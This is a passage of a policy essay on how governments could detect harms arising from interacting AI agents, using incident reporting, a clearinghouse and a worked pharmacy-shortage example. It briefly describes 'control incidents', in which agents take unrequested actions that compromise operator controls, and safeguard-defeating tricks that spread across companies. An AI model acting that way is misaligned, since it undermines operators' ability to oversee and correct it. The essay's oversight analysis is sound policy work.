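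The AI Office would also need people to do this work. In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* praised the Office's staff but wrote that there were too few of them and that urgent deadlines took up their time. As a result, they wrote, it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the Office. The chairs called for a foresight unit of people with strong technical records. They also supported expanding the AI safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team that implements the Act to 200.

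A foresight unit could warn that companies in an industry were about to connect their agents to each other. But the chairs didn't ask for new data or powers for the unit, so it would mainly help the AI Office decide where to use its existing powers. Nugteren's request addresses the problem more directly, because she wants specialists in multi-agent systems who would work with competition authorities and industry regulators.

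### Monitoring agents after release

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped write the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). One of their priorities is "ecosystem monitoring", which means tracking AI systems, the content they produce and their effects once people are using them. For agents, they want research on monitoring the companies that supply computing power, on IDs and reputation systems, and on the best points to intervene.

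A cloud company might notice thousands of agents from different developers becoming active at once, which no single developer could see. But it would not notice that a small pharmacy had run out of medicine, so computer monitoring would have to be combined with information about harm. The contributors also warn that people who want to avoid detection can get around most of these methods. Some popular agents already ignore the files that website owners use to tell automated programs to stay out.

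The contributors think rival companies and countries share an interest in pooling incident reports, much as competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. But they describe their text as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document", and leave governments to decide who should do the monitoring and with what powers.

### A financial-stability board for AI

The consultancy Eurasia Group proposed an early version of a more powerful body, a "Geotechnology Stability Board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board. The firm's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) compares governing AI with the Financial Stability Board's work.

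Mehta (2026) develops a similar idea in much more detail in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. Mehta argues that AI companies can miss dangers that build up across the industry because they mostly review one model at a time, as bank supervisors mostly examined one bank at a time before 2008. For example, a trick that defeats the safeguards of one company's agents may work on other companies' similar agents before those companies can react.

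Under Mehta's plan, company testers, independent researchers and government evaluators would send reports in a common format to a government clearinghouse. Its staff would sort them by severity, look for links between companies, and pass each one to one of four expert groups, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group would agree in advance what to do in an emergency, such as disconnecting a system from the network, so nobody would have to decide who was responsible while the danger grew.

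For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, receive the reports. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, would do the technical work. Neither can currently force companies to report AI incidents, so the plan would begin as a voluntary pilot.

The other half of the plan imitates the capital that banks must hold against losses. Riskier models would need more testing, tighter access or a slower release, and the requirements would rise for every company when capabilities across the industry were advancing quickly. One of Mehta's three measures estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

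effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely used system. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations that scores 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for reach has a compute-at-risk of 10²⁵. Ten such models add up to 10²⁶, whether or not they interact. The total can show that risk is growing across the industry, but the clearinghouse would have to find interaction harms by comparing reports.

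Mehta would start with the systems that AI companies use internally, because these are often the most capable and the least regulated. Products such as the pharmacy agents would come in a later phase.

### An accident investigator

Aviation offers another model. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, uses the attack on Hugging Face to show gaps in current rules. Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for compulsory reports. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

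Kara recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make a plan to fix the failure and share the lessons across the industry. Someone would then check that they had carried out the plan.

*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that the investigator should be separate from both the companies and the regulator, because otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. In aviation, airlines fly the planes, one agency sets the rules, and another, such as America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. An investigator might also have to examine the regulator's own decisions. In the German petrol market, for instance, it would have to ask whether the public price data helped keep prices high, which would be awkward for the office that collects the data.

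The NTSB's budget also gives a rough idea of the cost. For 2026, the NTSB (2025) asked Congress for $145 million for 445 full-time staff, or about $326,000 per person. At that rate, the 100 safety staff that the Code's chairs wanted would cost about $33 million a year, although pay and equipment costs would differ in Brussels.

Accident investigators usually begin with an accident that everyone knows about. Nobody would have reported a slow rise in petrol prices to them, so an investigator of AI harms would need help from people who look for patterns.

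### When small incidents add up

Gomez, Harré and colleagues designed a procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response (*Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, 2026). Its eight criteria include whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm is, whether the harm crosses borders, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones. A few events, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), go straight to the highest level even if nobody has been hurt yet.

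Gomez and colleagues tried the procedure on ten cases. Five warranted international coordination, two warranted an alert and three warranted no international response. The images that Grok made of undressed people show why it matters to assess related incidents as a group. At the peak, users created about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues rate a single image at 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but the whole series at 4 or 5.

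EU financial law already requires banks to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. California's AI law refers to a "single incident" and has no equivalent requirement. Gomez and colleagues find that the EU AI Act doesn't put pattern detection into practice either.

The scoring isn't entirely settled. When scored against detailed descriptions of each kind of harm, the Grok images never rose above level 3 in any one category, and the procedure had no way to add scores across categories. Ten cases are also a small sample, and other assessors might have judged them differently.

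Grouping by root cause wouldn't be enough for the pharmacy agents, because nobody would know the cause until someone had combined the companies' data. The "tolerance-based monitoring" that Gomez and colleagues propose would suit this case better. An authority would record the normal level of a continuing harm and step in when it rose too far, as banks do with fraud losses.

### Three companies' reports, put together

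Suppose a public body monitors medicine shortages in this way, using monthly figures from three software companies. The chain supplier sells ordering agents to pharmacy chains. The wholesale supplier sells agents that divide stock among customers. The small-pharmacy supplier sells a forecasting system to 1,000 independent pharmacies.

In a normal month, about 20 of those 1,000 pharmacies run seriously short of a medicine, but this month 60 do. None of the three suppliers has a malfunction to report. The small-pharmacy supplier assumes that the medicine is scarce everywhere, the chain supplier's agents show improving deliveries, and the wholesale supplier's agents gave every customer the same percentage of its order, as intended.

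The public body has set its tolerance at 40, so it investigates. It uses the wholesalers' names to identify the agents involved in supplying each small pharmacy.

| Agents involved in the small pharmacy's supply | Small pharmacies | Seriously short | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the chain agent nor the wholesale agent | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Chain agent only | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Wholesale agent only | 200 | 4 | 2% |
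| Both | 100 | 42 | 42% |

Without the wholesale supplier's report, the body would find shortages at 12 per cent of pharmacies using the chain agent and 2 per cent elsewhere. It would probably blame the chain agent, which did no harm when it dealt with other wholesale agents. The body needs all three reports to see that the shortages come from the combination of the two agents.

The table still doesn't prove the cause, because the medicine might happen to be scarcest in those 100 places. The body would therefore connect the two agents in a simulated market and see whether the chain's order kept rising.

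For this investigation, the three companies would have to supply the following data.

| Data | Who supplies it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, week and a common code for each wholesaler | All three | Matching the reports |
| Boxes needed, ordered and received | Chain and small-pharmacy suppliers | Showing that orders rose above what the chain needed |
| The rule for dividing stock | Wholesale supplier | Explaining why larger orders took stock from others |
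| Exact model and system versions, and a log of changes | All three | Checking whether the problem began with an update |
| The number of pharmacies without a shortage | Small-pharmacy supplier | Calculating the percentages |

Ezell and colleagues recommend the version numbers and change logs for incident investigations in general. The last row is easy to forget because incident reports describe only failures. Both agents were involved in 42 of the 60 shortages, or 70 per cent. That share is notable because only 100 of the 1,000 pharmacies, or 10 per cent, dealt with both agents.

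The body could then require the wholesale supplier to ignore any part of an order above last year's sales. This would give the small pharmacies their fair share again, and one software update would protect every customer of every wholesaler that used the agent. The body could also warn authorities in other countries and require makers of ordering agents to test for climbing orders.

The AI Office could do little of this today, because the AI Act's main duties don't cover the suppliers of such agents. Lawmakers would have to let the body demand routine data from such companies, test their products and order changes even when no product was defective.

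### What governments and companies have started

The United States had no central database of AI incidents in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). In October 2026, the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and asked a senior defence official, Emil Michael, to design a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Hoefer also reports that three federal agencies published voluntary practices a day later for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents.

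The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. They also want reports of near misses, and they recommend that developers keep tamper-resistant logs and look for root causes. A collection of such reports could show which failures recur at several companies. But it would not include the pharmacy agents, because both did what their operators had told them.

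Some developers exchange information privately. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about security flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers only national security and public safety, and it is unclear how the companies use it.

Financial authorities already share some information about AI across borders. Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the Financial Stability Board was asking its members about the risk of cyberattacks using Anthropic's Mythos model. The Board brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, so it can collect observations that no national supervisor has. That inquiry covered a single model, but the Board could also ask its members which banks' agents had started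 to affect each other.

In work on technical standards, the Singapore Consensus finds the most agreement on how to identify agents and less progress on detecting and correcting harmful behaviour. Most tools that monitor agents still operate inside one company's system.

### Whether a public body could do the job

Regulators may not have enough skilled staff. The Code's chairs reply that governments can recruit them by changing how they hire. Britain's AI Security Institute used head-hunters, unusually high pay and fast decisions to attract experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it has no regulation to enforce. Mehta notes that the work of CAISI in the United States shifted towards standards and innovation in 2025, and that its tests concentrate on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. Governments can therefore employ experts without asking them to study interactions.

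Governments can also use outside experts. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a pilot in Connecticut from 2027 to 2030, in which the state may approve up to five independent organisations to check whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk. This would add skilled people, but if each organisation checked one model at a time, somebody would still have to compare their results. *The Law of Stop* goes further and argues that outside evaluators should have enforceable rights to inspect models, contest findings and get answers from the authority in charge.

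A central collection of reports would be a target for spies and criminals, especially if it described security flaws that companies had not yet fixed. Companies also have reason to worry because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report can show a plaintiff or prosecutor what the company knew and when. Kara therefore suggests trying safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and honestly.

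Too much legal protection for reported information would hurt victims, who already struggle to prove which agent caused a harm. A law could keep the report out of court but leave the original logs available as evidence. Much of the routine data can also be less sensitive. In the example with three suppliers, the body found the pattern from counts and wholesaler codes, without patients' names or companies' source code.

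Companies might also look less carefully for interaction harms if a public body was looking too. A supplier could treat the body's silence as approval, much as agents in the team experiments checked less when others shared the work. This is a good reason to keep the companies' own duties and let the body add to them, as Ofcom does when it tells online services which risks to consider. The body could also ask each company for its test results before sharing its own findings.

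The three suppliers could also be in three countries, which would be a problem for national bodies. The Future Society's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026) calls existing ways of sharing and responding to cross-border AI risks inadequate. Mehta proposes copying international banking rules, under which countries agree on common standards and each applies them through its own supervisor. If all countries used the same report format, their authorities could combine counts without a world regulator, but they would still need laws that let them exchange confidential data.

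The most persuasive objection to creating a new body is that existing regulators may be better placed to do the work. A medicines regulator understands shortages, and a competition authority can already demand data from fuel stations. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), which studied earlier crises, concludes that governance created in response to a crisis works best when it builds on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. Financial regulators may also gain some control over AI developers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) expects Britain to designate major AI providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would give them duties similar to those of financial firms.

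A regulator for one industry would have trouble recognising a problem that appears in several. Suppose a model update makes AI agents request larger amounts whenever they receive less than they requested. A medicines regulator might see shortages, a bank supervisor might see larger requests for credit, and an energy regulator might see excessive bids for power. Each could treat the problem as confined to its own industry. A small central team that received all three reports could identify the update as the cause and ask the developer to reverse it. In the meantime, the medicines regulator could tell wholesalers to cap orders.
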